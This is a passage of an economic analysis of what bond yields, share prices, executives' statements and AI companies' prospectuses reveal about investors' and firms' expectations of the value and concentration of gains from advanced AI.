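Here γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. Precaution is how much the rate falls because uncertainty about the future makes people save more. If γ is 2, an extra percentage point of annual growth raises the rate by two points, and so does a two-point increase in the annual chance of extinction. A high rate therefore doesn't show whether investors expect an enormous prize or a disaster.

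*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) calculates how high interest rates should be if productivity grows by 30 percent a year once transformative AI arrives. In the version of the model closest to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's, 30-year real rates rise from about 2.8 percent to 5.7 percent as soon as households adopt the arrival dates forecast on the website Metaculus, and to 7.2 percent if they adopt those of the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In late October 2026, the ten-year Treasury yield was just under 5 percent before inflation, according to The Business Times' *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech’s strong earnings* (2026). If investors expected inflation of 2.5 percent, the real rate was about 2.5 percent. Investors confident of explosive growth within a decade should have demanded a much higher rate.

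Even a high interest rate would be evidence of AGI's total value, not of how much the winner would gain. If AGI made one company's owners very rich and left everyone else's finances unchanged, most people would have no new reason to save less.

### Bond yields around model releases

Deficits, central banks and wars also affect interest rates, so the level of rates is weak evidence about AI. An event study, which measures how prices move in a short window around a piece of news, can remove some of these influences. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. It measured how US government bond yields changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after, then repeated the measurement with 30 days on each side.

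Bond yields fell after the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if the releases had made rapid growth or catastrophe seem more likely. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation can't fully explain the drop.

To see whether chance could produce such a fall, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found that if releases had no effect, changes this large would turn up about 4 percent of the time for the shorter window and 13 percent for the longer one (p = 0.04 and 0.13). The result is stronger for the 17 releases around which Metaculus forecasters moved their predicted date for AGI closer (p = 0.007 and 0.04). Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

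The windows are long and often overlap, and the fall in yields typically begins 10 to 15 days before the release. Some outsiders get early access to models, but other news can also move yields in that time. For example, GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out any single date barely changes the results, but leaving out certain pairs or trios makes them statistically insignificant.

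In the simplest model, falling yields mean investors came to expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering. The implied changes are hard to believe. With γ at 2, the average release would have lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points of growth, most of what a rich economy normally achieves, or 2.9 points of probability. Since a probability can't fall below zero, investors would have had to put the annual chance at 2.9 percent or more at the start, or about 26 percent over ten years, unless the chance rose again between releases.

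Several economists have proposed ways for yields to fall while investors expect faster growth. Andrews and Farboodi describe a later model by Maresca in which AI enriches people who own risky assets and threatens the wages of people who hold bonds. The bondholders expect to be poorer, so they accept a lower return on their savings. Ricardo Caballero proposes that the gains go to wealthy households, which save a larger share of any extra money and put some of it into safe assets. If either is right, lower yields are a sign that investors expect a few people to receive most of the gains from AI.

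In the post *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig argue that good news about AI makes government debt safer, because tax revenue rises much more than spending when the American economy grows faster. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and lower yields by about 0.7 points. Ten-year yields fell by 0.09 points over 15 days around the 17 releases in an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study. By that estimate, an extra 0.013 points of annual growth would be enough to explain the fall. However, safer debt should also have made insurance against an American default cheaper, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in its price.

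These explanations don't account for yields falling on good news about AI but not rising on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" releases were mildly good news. Forecasters' probability of human-level AI before 2040 still rose by an average of 0.5 points around those releases, compared with 1.3 points around the others.

Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved clearly around the releases. That is weak evidence that the typical release didn't change what investors expected chip sellers to earn. But Nvidia's price swings so much over a month that a modest effect would be hard to detect.

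### Open and closed models

Almost all of those 30 releases were closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) also covers open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Its sample has 24 closed and 23 open releases from late 2022 to August 2025, and its main window runs from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after.

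Thirty-year yields fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The difference between the two is statistically significant, but the rise around open releases is only borderline significant. Across all 47 releases, Björkegren found an average change close to zero. If the simple model is right, investors' expectations of growth and catastrophe may have hardly changed overall.

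Open models tend to be less capable, and Chinese labs make many of them, but neither fact explained the difference. It also didn't matter whether forecasters had moved their AGI date closer, which seems to conflict with Andrews and Farboodi's result. The two studies use different samples, however. When Björkegren looked only at closed releases, yields seemed to fall more on good news, though the estimate is very imprecise.

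The pattern would make sense if investors think closed models concentrate the gains from AI while open models spread them. Widely shared growth should raise interest rates, and on Maresca's or Caballero's account concentrated gains should lower them. If this explanation is right, the pattern would be rare evidence that investors distinguish between the total value of AI and the developers' share. But Björkegren lists other possibilities, such as firms borrowing to build their own systems on open models, or the release dates coinciding with other news. The gap between open and closed releases is also smaller for inflation-protected bonds (0.15 to 0.18 points) than for ordinary ones (0.27 to 0.30). About two fifths of the gap for ordinary bonds therefore seems to come from expected inflation, which has no obvious connection to who gets the gains from AI.

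### Saving for a share and buying insurance

A household may save more if it thinks its wealth will determine how much it gains from AI. In Maresca's 2025 model, AI eventually does all the work, and each household receives a share of AI's wages that depends on how much capital it owns when the technology arrives. Every household therefore saves more to get a larger share, but because they all do, no household's share grows and they all have less to spend in the meantime.

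In this model, more saving comes with much higher interest rates, although it normally lowers them. Only capital, such as a stake in a business, counts toward a household's share of AI's wages, so nobody will hold a bond unless it pays far more. One-year real rates start at 9.9 percent with Cotra's forecast and 16.3 percent with Metaculus's, compared with about 3 percent when wealth doesn't affect a household's share. Households save around 80 percent of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. If bonds counted as much as capital, the extra saving would lower their yields instead. Competition for wealth could therefore raise or lower bond yields, depending on which assets people think will give them a claim on AI.

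Maresca also varies how strongly wealth determines each household's share of AI's wages. In the baseline, a household with 10 percent more capital gets a 10 percent larger share. If the effect of wealth were much stronger, the outcome would be close to winner-take-all. With Metaculus's forecast, doubling the strength from 2 to 4 raises one-year interest rates only from 17.7 to 18.5 percent. In this model, interest rates are very sensitive to whether wealth matters at all, but we can infer little from them about how unequal the final division will be.

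AI share prices are harder to read as forecasts if people also buy the shares as insurance. In *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), people do so because they fear that AI will take their income. In the paper's main example, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half but cuts the typical household's share of it in half, so the household consumes 25 percent less. With risk aversion (γ) at 4, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the household as before. Ignoring interest, the household would pay about $3.20 for a 1 percent chance of $100 in that future, although the average payout is only $1. Someone who read that price as a plain forecast would overestimate either the probability or the prize by a factor of about three.

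In the model, a 1 percent annual chance of such a leap makes AI shares roughly twice as expensive as other shares, relative to their dividends. Part of the gap arises because AI companies' dividends also grow faster if the leap happens, not because the shares serve as insurance. The premium depends on how little of the AI industry ordinary investors can buy. They can now buy shares in Anthropic and in xAI's owner SpaceX, but not in companies that don't exist yet.

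Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote only the preface, and AI agents generated the rest. He says one of the paper's propositions, about whether households would block AI development, is wrong as stated. The insurance idea comes from earlier work by Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas. Nobody has yet measured how much of the price of AI shares it explains.

### The fall in Nvidia's shares after DeepSeek's release

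On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost $589 billion of its market value, a record for one company in one day. International Business Times Australia's *Alphabet Stock Plunges 13% in Worst Day Since IPO* (2026) puts the loss at $593 billion. Press reports attributed the fall to the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which had released R1 a week earlier. R1 is an open-weight model that seemed to rival leading American models at a much lower cost.

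Other share prices that day help show which expected profits investors had lowered. The chip company Broadcom fell about 17 percent, as much as Nvidia, and the power producer Constellation Energy fell about 21 percent. Microsoft, which was entitled to part of OpenAI's profits, fell only about 2 percent, and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, fell about 4 percent. Apple rose about 3 percent and the software company Salesforce rose about 4 percent, and both stood to gain from cheaper AI because they buy it.

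Investors therefore seem to have lowered their estimates of what companies would earn by supplying chips and power, not their estimates of AI's total value. If a model needs a tenth as much computing, its users keep most of the saving, and chip sales fall unless people use ten times as much AI. The five hyperscalers' capital expenditure has more than doubled since 2025, so investors who expected demand for chips to shrink were wrong.

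Investors could also have sold Nvidia because they thought being first had become less valuable. If rivals can copy a leading model cheaply, labs have less reason to buy chips for a race. But a smaller reward for being first should have hurt the labs' owners at least as much as their suppliers, and Microsoft and Alphabet fell much less than Nvidia. This comparison is imperfect because both companies have huge businesses outside AI, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares. Any fall in OpenAI's value was temporary, since its valuation more than tripled in the year to October 2025.

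The week's delay makes it harder to be sure what investors were reacting to. Björkegren cites it as an example of how long markets can take to understand a release. Other open releases had no consistent effect on technology shares. In 2023 and 2024, Nvidia and several large technology companies did worse around open releases than around closed ones, but many of the differences weren't statistically significant. When 2025 is included, the difference for the S&P 500 disappears.

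### Share prices and spending in October 2026

Meta published its third-quarter results after the market closed on October 21, 2026. Its shares rose at first, then fell as investors took in that Meta was raising its future spending commitments by $125 billion, to $825 billion. The shares closed 6.1 percent lower the next day. Because they had first risen on the results, the commitments are the most likely cause of the fall.

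The Business Times reported that investors in technology shares had other worries. Comments from CoreWeave had drawn attention to how much of the data center boom depends on debt, Anthropic had told investors that its growth was slowing, and oil prices were climbing. Interest rates had also been rising, which makes borrowing more expensive and distant profits less valuable. But that week investors were buying Treasury bonds for safety, and the ten-year yield dropped below 5 percent for the first time in a month. A new jump in rates therefore probably didn't cause the fall.

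When a company's shares fall because it plans to spend more, investors think the extra spending will bring in less than it costs. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion commits another $100 billion, measured in today's money, and its market value falls by 6 percent, or $60 billion. If nothing else has changed, investors value the return on that spending at $40 billion. They might see a 4 percent chance of a $1 trillion prize. A manager who puts that chance at 20 percent would value the return at $200 billion, twice what the company is spending.

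Meta's fall could thus mean that investors expect an enormous prize but doubt that Meta will win it, or that Meta's managers are spending for reasons of their own. Either way, Meta's budget is evidence of what its managers believe or want, not of what its shareholders believe.

The price of insurance against a default by Meta also jumped to a new high. A risky investment worth its cost could have hurt Meta's lenders, who don't share in a big success, but it should have helped shareholders. Since both lost, investors probably thought the commitments had made the whole company less valuable.

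That conclusion assumes that the announcement revealed only a decision to spend more. Investors could also have learned from it that chips cost more than they had thought, or that Meta needs to spend more just to keep up with its rivals. In either case, the shares would fall even if spending the money was better than not spending it.

Alphabet's fall a week later is weaker evidence about spending. On October 29, the day after it reported results, its shares fell 12.6 percent, erasing roughly $500 billion in market value (Gulf News, *Google-parent Alphabet ends down more than 12% on disappointing results*), after being down as much as 13.7 percent during the day (NDTV Profit, *Alphabet Shares Extend Decline To 13.7%, Biggest Drop On Record* (2026)). But Alphabet had left its forecast for 2026 capital expenditure unchanged and repeated an earlier warning of a significant increase in 2027. It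 gave no figure for that increase, though, and some investors may have raised their estimates.

The weakness in search was new. Revenue from search and related advertising grew 12 percent to $63.3 billion, below the roughly $65 billion analysts had expected. It had grown 19 percent in the first quarter and 17 percent in the second, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). The Straits Times' *Google’s AI bet bites back in record US$500b market wipeout* reported that Alphabet's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, said queries in the search engine's AI Mode earn less from advertising. International Business Times Australia, citing a summary of the same call, reports that he mainly blamed exchange rates and weakness in retail and media advertising.

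A shortfall of $1.7 billion in a quarter, or about $7 billion a year, can't by itself justify a loss of $500 billion. If search explains most of the fall, investors must have concluded that AI will hold back Alphabet's search business for many years. They would then have raised their estimate of how much an existing company can lose to AI, and they could also have raised their estimate of what AI is worth to everyone else.

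Investors were also concerned about cash. Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more than it took in, when analysts had expected it to roughly break even. However, International Business Times UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) notes that the total included $5.2 billion for an old European fine, as well as an inventory of chips that Alphabet plans to sell. The profit miss was partly due to a paper loss on its SpaceX stake. Cloud revenue, the part of the results most closely tied to data center spending, doubled to $30.7 billion and beat expectations. Because all this news came at once, nobody can say how much of the $500 billion was a reaction to capital expenditure.

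Share prices also give little sign that investors expect these companies to win an enormous prize. In late October, the Magnificent Seven, a group of large technology companies that includes Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, traded at less than 24 times expected earnings, according to The Business Times. That was down from 33 a year earlier and below the ten-year average of about 29. A company likely to win a prize many times larger than its present profits should trade at an unusually high multiple of its earnings. Higher interest rates pull multiples down, so the decline doesn't prove that investors now expect less from AI. But within a month, other investors were valuing OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $1 trillion each. Investors may expect more of the gains to go to the labs than to the companies building their data centers.

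### Prizes that market prices leave out

Share prices include a prize only if shareholders can expect to collect and spend it. Suppose winning gives a lab's founders great influence over governments and other companies but adds nothing to the lab's profits. The share price wouldn't rise, although the founders might race harder for that influence than for money. A state's military advantage doesn't appear in any share price either, except through what the state pays its suppliers.

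If investors expect governments to tax or seize 80 percent of a $10 trillion prize, share prices will reflect only the remaining $2 trillion. A government deciding how hard to push its own companies would still have the full $10 trillion at stake.

Investors also have no reason to pay for dividends in a future where everybody is dead, or where goods are so plentiful that money doesn't matter. Suppose they see a 30 percent chance of AGI but think money would stop mattering in two thirds of those cases. Share prices would then reflect only the remaining 10 percent, and an observer could mistake this for doubt that AGI will arrive. If a future where money doesn't matter became more likely, shares and bonds that pay out at the same date would lose value in the same proportion, so comparing their prices couldn't reveal the change. Andrews and Farboodi used this as a test. Ordinary Treasuries gained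 value relative to inflation-protected ones around model releases, at least at long maturities, so a change in the chance of such a future can't be the only reason yields fell.

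## What executives and prospectuses say the prize is

Executives can describe parts of the prize that share prices leave out, such as power over governments or rivals. But they are usually speaking to people whose money, work or political support they want, and they often conflate quantities that are separate in race models. For example, "AI will transform the economy" is a claim about total value. We can't infer anything about the prize spread from it unless the speaker also says how much the winner would keep, how long its lead would last or what would happen to everyone else.

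### What AI would be worth to everybody

In its prospectus, Anthropic predicts that AI will transform every sector of the economy "in ways greater than the impact of industrialization, electricity, semiconductors and the internet", as Saini and Wang (2026) reported for Reuters. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, made a similar comparison in January 2018, almost five years before ChatGPT, when he called AI more profound than electricity or fire. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years.

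Anthropic compares AI to electricity and the internet, which made the world much richer. But Nordhaus found that innovators have kept only about 2.2 percent of what their innovations were worth, so an investor could accept Anthropic's comparison and still expect AI developers to earn little.

Anthropic also cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative global impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, and suggests that this is probably too low, according to Mint. If the estimate covers the six years from 2026, it averages $3.75 trillion a year, or about 3 percent of last year's world GDP of $118 trillion. That is far less than industrialization added, so Anthropic could hardly have endorsed the estimate while comparing AI to industrialization.

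IDC's "impact" is also not the same as a gain to society. In a similar estimate from 2024, IDC included the knock-on effects of AI spending on suppliers and households. A method like that can count a hospital's spending on AI as impact even if its patients are no better off.

Even if the whole $22.5 trillion were a gain to society, a 2.2 percent share would give all innovators together about $500 billion above a normal return over the whole period. In late October 2026, Saini and Wang reported that some current and prospective investors were valuing Anthropic alone at about $1.5 trillion, three times as much. Those investors may think IDC's estimate is too low, expect developers to keep much more than innovators usually do, or expect most of the profit to come after 2031.

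### What the winner would keep

At a venture capital event in May 2019, Sam Altman made the largest claim about the winner's share. He said that if OpenAI succeeded in building AGI, it could "maybe capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". The light cone is everything a signal from Earth could ever reach. Altman was explaining why OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, and while the remark made the cap sound necessary, it also made the investment sound attractive.

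In March 2023, Sam Altman gave the New York Times three figures for the wealth that OpenAI might capture and redistribute: $100 billion, $1 trillion and $100 trillion. The largest is a thousand times the smallest, so he was evidently not working from a forecast. OpenAI was more cautious in its terms for investors, advising them to view their money in the spirit of a donation because it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI.

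Amodei was more specific in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He imagined AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps the companies that build products on AI earning about $3 trillion a year in revenue and being worth about $30 trillion. He was warning about extreme personal fortunes rather than raising money. His figures are close to the developers' share, though they cover more companies and measure revenue and market value rather than profit. He didn't say how the labs would divide the money, so his figures don't show the prize spread.

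In its prospectus, Anthropic comes closest to discussing the prize when it warns that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It presents this as a danger to society and does not claim that the wealth would go to Anthropic.

### Whether a lead would last

The best-known claim that a lead would be permanent comes from a pitch deck that Anthropic showed investors in 2023. According to TechCrunch, which obtained the deck that April, Anthropic believed that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Anthropic wanted to raise up to $5 billion, and this forecast gave investors who believed it a reason to invest soon.

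In its deck, Anthropic predicted that a leading group of companies would stay permanently ahead of everyone else. People often quote this as a winner-take-all forecast, but Anthropic wrote "companies", in the plural. Under that forecast, a place in the group could be worth a fortune, with very little extra for coming first.

On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026, Amodei compared AI to cloud computing, which has three or perhaps four large providers because entry is so expensive, and said he expected a similar number in AI. He added that AI models differ from one another more than clouds do, so competition need not drive profits to zero. In January 2025, he argued for restricting chip exports to China partly because a temporary American lead might become durable if AI helps build better AI, though he said it was unclear whether the lead would last.

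Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, doubts that even a leading group would be safe from competition. He told Patel in February 2025 that businesses would want more than one AI supplier and that open-source models would keep closed ones in check. That November, he told Patel that a company that only makes models may suffer a "winner's curse", because a single copy could turn its work into a commodity. Microsoft sells computing power and software that work with many labs' models, so it benefits if customers see models as interchangeable. But by then it also owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, which gave it a reason to present OpenAI's models as hard to replace.

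Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also argued that a lasting lead was unlikely, in a July 2024 letter defending Meta's decision to give its models away. He expected AI development to stay so competitive that releasing any one model would not give away a massive advantage. Meta does not need to sell access to models, so it could hold that view more easily than Anthropic could.

Anthropic now warns investors that the differences between advanced models may narrow, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The article also reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If customers pay mainly for the newest model, Anthropic has to keep renewing its lead, as in the endless race that Askell and colleagues describe. But many of these customers may just have switched from an older Claude model, in which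 case the figure shows little about how easily they would leave for a rival.

### What falling behind would cost

Executives discuss the consequences of losing more often than the reward for winning, especially when shareholders ask about spending. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, Pichai said the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, because Alphabet could find other uses for any extra data centers.

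His statement could be true even if AGI never arrives. Suppose Alphabet builds $10 billion of capacity too early and loses $2 billion waiting for demand. If building $10 billion too little would have cost it $4 billion in profit from ordinary cloud customers, underinvesting is the greater risk.

Zuckerberg said on the *Access* podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. If Meta planned for superintelligence in five years and it came in three, he said, the company would be out of position for the most important technology in history.

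As a rough calculation, suppose Meta wastes $200 billion if superintelligence comes late and avoids some larger loss if it comes early. If Zuckerberg thinks an early arrival is 20 percent likely, the spending breaks even when the avoided loss is $800 billion. At 50 percent, it breaks even at $200 billion. He gave no probability, so his statement is consistent with either figure. Both figures include any losses to Meta's present business as well as any new profit it would miss.

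In November 2025, while defending about $1.4 trillion of OpenAI's commitments, Altman wrote that the company was more likely to have too little computing power than too much, and that having too little would hurt it more. In 2024, the investor Gavin Baker said that Google's co-founder Larry Page had often told colleagues he would rather go bankrupt than lose the AI race. Page has not said so publicly, so the quotation deserves little weight.

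Anthropic's prospectus is vaguer about the size of the loss. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), it says that the company's success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most capable models, and that failing to do so could "adversely affect" the business, which could mean anything from a bad quarter to bankruptcy.

### If Anthropic fails to automate its own research

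Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making a much stronger claim, that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. This is his summary, not a quotation from the filing.

The passages reporters have described are more guarded. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic treats recursive self-improvement mainly as a hazard. Models could pass their flaws on to later models, and new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic writes in its amended filing that it may soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress, though it has not found that any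 current model exceeds it. It also doesn't currently expect to be able to safely let Claude build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight.

If Mowshowitz is right about the business plan, the claim that Anthropic would lose if it failed to automate its research is still consistent with two very different races. The first lab to automate its research might improve so quickly that nobody could catch up, which would make the race close to winner-take-all. Or every leading lab might automate its research at about the same time, in which case success would only keep a lab level with its rivals, though failure would still be ruinous. The claim alone doesn't show which race Anthropic expects.

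In both cases, a lab that waits until automation is safe could lose to one that doesn't. Anthropic acknowledges a milder version of this problem, warning that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors that don't adopt similar limits, Yeni Şafak reports. This is the trade-off in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but Anthropic doesn't quantify it.

### How much legal liability helps

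Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it carries no direct penalty for the speaker, whether or not it is true. Interviews, essays and the forecasts in fundraising pitches are mostly cheap talk. A company that lies to investors about its revenue commits fraud, but if it predicts that rivals will never catch up, investors would struggle to prove that it never believed the prediction.

A prospectus carries more legal risk. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a materially false statement or a misleading omission in its registration statement, even if the company didn't intend to deceive them. Before a listing, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may ask the company to substantiate claims about its business, as Augment explains. But the SEC does not vouch for a prospectus's accuracy, as the standard notice on the cover of Anthropic's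 *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) makes clear.

The law is much stricter about facts than about opinions. In a 2015 case involving the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company hides facts about the basis for that opinion. Anthropic's comparison with industrialization begins "We believe". To win a case over it, an investor would probably have to show that Anthropic didn't believe it or had concealed something important. Making the claim in the prospectus therefore carries only a little more legal risk than making it in an interview.

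Liability also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of. Shareholders can sue over a risk the company left out, but they have little reason to sue over a warning that never came true. Courts are also more likely to excuse a failed forecast if the company gave specific warnings with it. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. According to Chakravorti (2026), Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors.

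Anthropic warns both that AI may concentrate wealth and that its models may become hard to tell apart from its rivals'. The two warnings imply very different prizes, but Anthropic has no reason not to list both, and neither shows how likely it thinks that outcome is. The same caution applies to its statement, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), that it "cannot assure" investors it will achieve its purpose, since any company's lawyers would advise it to write something similar.

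The most useful facts in a prospectus are those that somebody can check and that the company would rather not disclose, such as the share of revenue that comes from new models, or Anthropic's agreement to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceX through 2029. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, points out that this is far more than SpaceX disclosed in its own prospectus in May. SpaceX may not have hidden anything, because a prospectus describes a company only as of its date, and the two companies signed and amended several agreements between May and October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

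The agreement is also better evidence of what SpaceX expects than most things its executives could say. SpaceX owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic, yet it will rent Anthropic about $3.1 billion of computing a month. If SpaceX expected one lab to win everything and thought xAI had a good chance of being that lab, it would be reluctant to supply a rival on that scale. It might still do so if it needed the cash or had more chips than xAI could use.

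### The same speaker to different audiences

When an executive describes the prize differently to different people at about the same time, the audience probably explains at least some of the difference. In September 2025, Zuckerberg told podcast listeners that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars. On an earnings call six weeks later, he told investors that in the worst case Meta would slow its construction for a while and grow into what it had built. He gave the same reason for spending both times, but the possible loss sounded much smaller in his remarks to investors, who would bear it.

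Altman's change is harder to interpret. His 2019 remark about capturing all future value suited OpenAI, which had just capped its investors' returns, as did his 2025 forecast of many successful AGI companies, when it wanted to remove the caps. But several strong rivals had also appeared in those six years, so he may simply have changed his mind.

Amodei's public estimates of AI risk are more alarming than what Anthropic seems to tell investors. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 percent. In the prospectus, Anthropic writes that advanced AI "could pose" catastrophic or existential risks. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to accept costs for safety because it wants to look as much like a normal business as possible. Even so, the prospectus contains plenty of grand language, including a promise of an "age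 of miracles" that Garfinkle quotes.

Executives can also speak more strongly without changing their minds. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) quotes Amodei as saying that, as powerful AI came closer, he had wanted to say what he believed "more forcefully, more publicly". Anyone comparing his interviews over the years could mistake this for a rising estimate of the prize. Silence can also mislead, as when Anthropic declined to answer the Los Angeles Times because of the quiet-period rules that restrict what companies say around a listing.

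A statement is more credible if the speaker gives something up to act on it, though the action may have other causes. Saini and Wang report that in September 2026 Altman said OpenAI would not list its shares that year, citing safety, and called even a 10 percent risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". Waiting delays OpenAI's access to a great deal of money, but it also lets the company see how investors receive Anthropic, which Yeni Şafak gives as the reason for the delay.

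Private messages that later became public in court are probably better evidence than interviews, because the people writing them weren't trying to impress investors or voters. In September 2017, OpenAI's co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Elon Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that they worried Musk could become a dictator himself if he controlled OpenAI. At least some of the founders evidently took seriously the idea that the prize was mainly power, and that one winner could keep all of it permanently. But Sutskever and Brockman were also negotiating with Musk over who would run the company, and the danger of a dictatorship was their best argument for refusing him control.

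In a June 2019 email, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Nadella and Bill Gates that he was very worried about Google's lead in AI and that Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. He wrote about Google's better search and email features, not about AGI. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. Microsoft invested $1 billion the next month.

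## Whether committed capital matches the stated payoffs

A company can spend far less than the AGI payoff its executives promise and still believe in that payoff. Comparing the two is therefore an imperfect test of sincerity, even though a company that expects such a payoff should be willing to pay a great deal for a chance at it.

### The most a firm should pay

A risk-neutral firm values a 10 percent chance of $100 exactly as much as $10 in hand. For its whole chance at the prize, such a firm should pay at most

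chance the prize exists × chance of winning it × prize ÷ (1 + d)ᵗ,

where d and t are again the discount rate and the number of years until the prize arrives. Take a $10 trillion prize that arrives in five years, with a 30 percent chance of existing, a 20 percent chance of winning and a 15 percent discount rate. The expected prize is $600 billion, and discounting halves it to about $300 billion.

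Amazon alone expects capital expenditure of about $220 billion in 2026, nearly three quarters of that ceiling. But cloud customers will pay for much of this capacity, and only the rest counts against the ceiling.

As in the contest model, whether the next dollar is worth spending depends on how much it raises the chance of winning, not on the ceiling. In this example, a certain win would be worth about $1.5 trillion today, so each percentage point of winning chance is worth about $15 billion. An extra $100 billion is worth spending only if it adds at least 6.7 points. Under the Tullock formula, five equal firms competing for this same prize would each spend about $240 billion if the contest sensitivity r is 1, but only $24 billion if r is 0.1.

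A firm that spends more than the ceiling must expect a larger or more likely prize, or some other return. Spending less may only mean that the firm thinks more money wouldn't help it win.

### What Amodei's and Musk's forecasts would require

Wachter and Wachter translate some executives' forecasts into the terms of their investment model. Dario Amodei has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of AI systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Wachter and Wachter treat this as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, the average for cognitive work. These workers would add about $52 trillion a year, or 44 percent of last year's world GDP.

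In the model, the AI sector's output is about $2.34 trillion at the end of 2027, so it would have to grow 22-fold to match Amodei's forecast. That would take about three more productivity jumps of 2.7-fold each, after the one that explains spending through 2027. Even the singularity scenario includes only two more. Companies certain of Amodei's forecast would also want about 22 times as much capital as the first jump justifies, or about $37 trillion.

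The figure of 300 million workers is Wachter and Wachter's interpretation, and the result depends heavily on it. In January 2026, Amodei spoke of 50 million geniuses in each cluster of computers, according to *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). At $175,000 per worker, one cluster would add $8.75 trillion a year. That would take fewer than two further jumps, so it falls within the paper's scenarios. Six clusters would bring the total back to 300 million workers. A Nobel-level worker might produce far more than $175,000 a year, but 300 million new workers would also compete with one another, which would lower the value of each one's work.

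The $52 trillion is a total value, and AI companies would collect only part of it. In his January essay, Amodei imagined yearly industry revenue of $3 trillion, about 6 percent of that total. So he could believe in the whole $52 trillion and still have reason to spend far less than it seems to justify.

Elon Musk has forecast that the economy will double in five or six years, while the singularity scenario adds 58 percent by 2030. He also expects that within about five years, companies will launch a few hundred gigawatts of AI computing into space each year. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, launches at that rate would eventually sustain about 1,000 gigawatts of capacity. Wachter and Wachter find that, at $12.5 billion per gigawatt, this roughly matches the $13 trillion of capital in the singularity scenario.

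That match may depend on a misreading. Wachter and Wachter cite Amodei for a cost of $10–15 billion per gigawatt, but on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 he said $10–15 billion a year. If he meant an annual cost, and each dollar of capital has to earn 40 cents a year as in their model, a gigawatt costs about $31 billion to build. Musk's 1,000 gigawatts would then cost about $31 trillion, which would put his forecast about one jump beyond the singularity scenario too.

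The same ambiguity affects whether the industry is investing enough to meet Amodei's forecast. He told Patel that the industry might build 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At $12.5 billion per gigawatt, the 2028 capacity would cost $1.25 trillion, within the $1.5 trillion that UBS forecasts for AI capital expenditure that year. At $31 billion per gigawatt, it would cost $3.1 trillion, about twice the UBS forecast.

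### What OpenAI and Anthropic plan to spend

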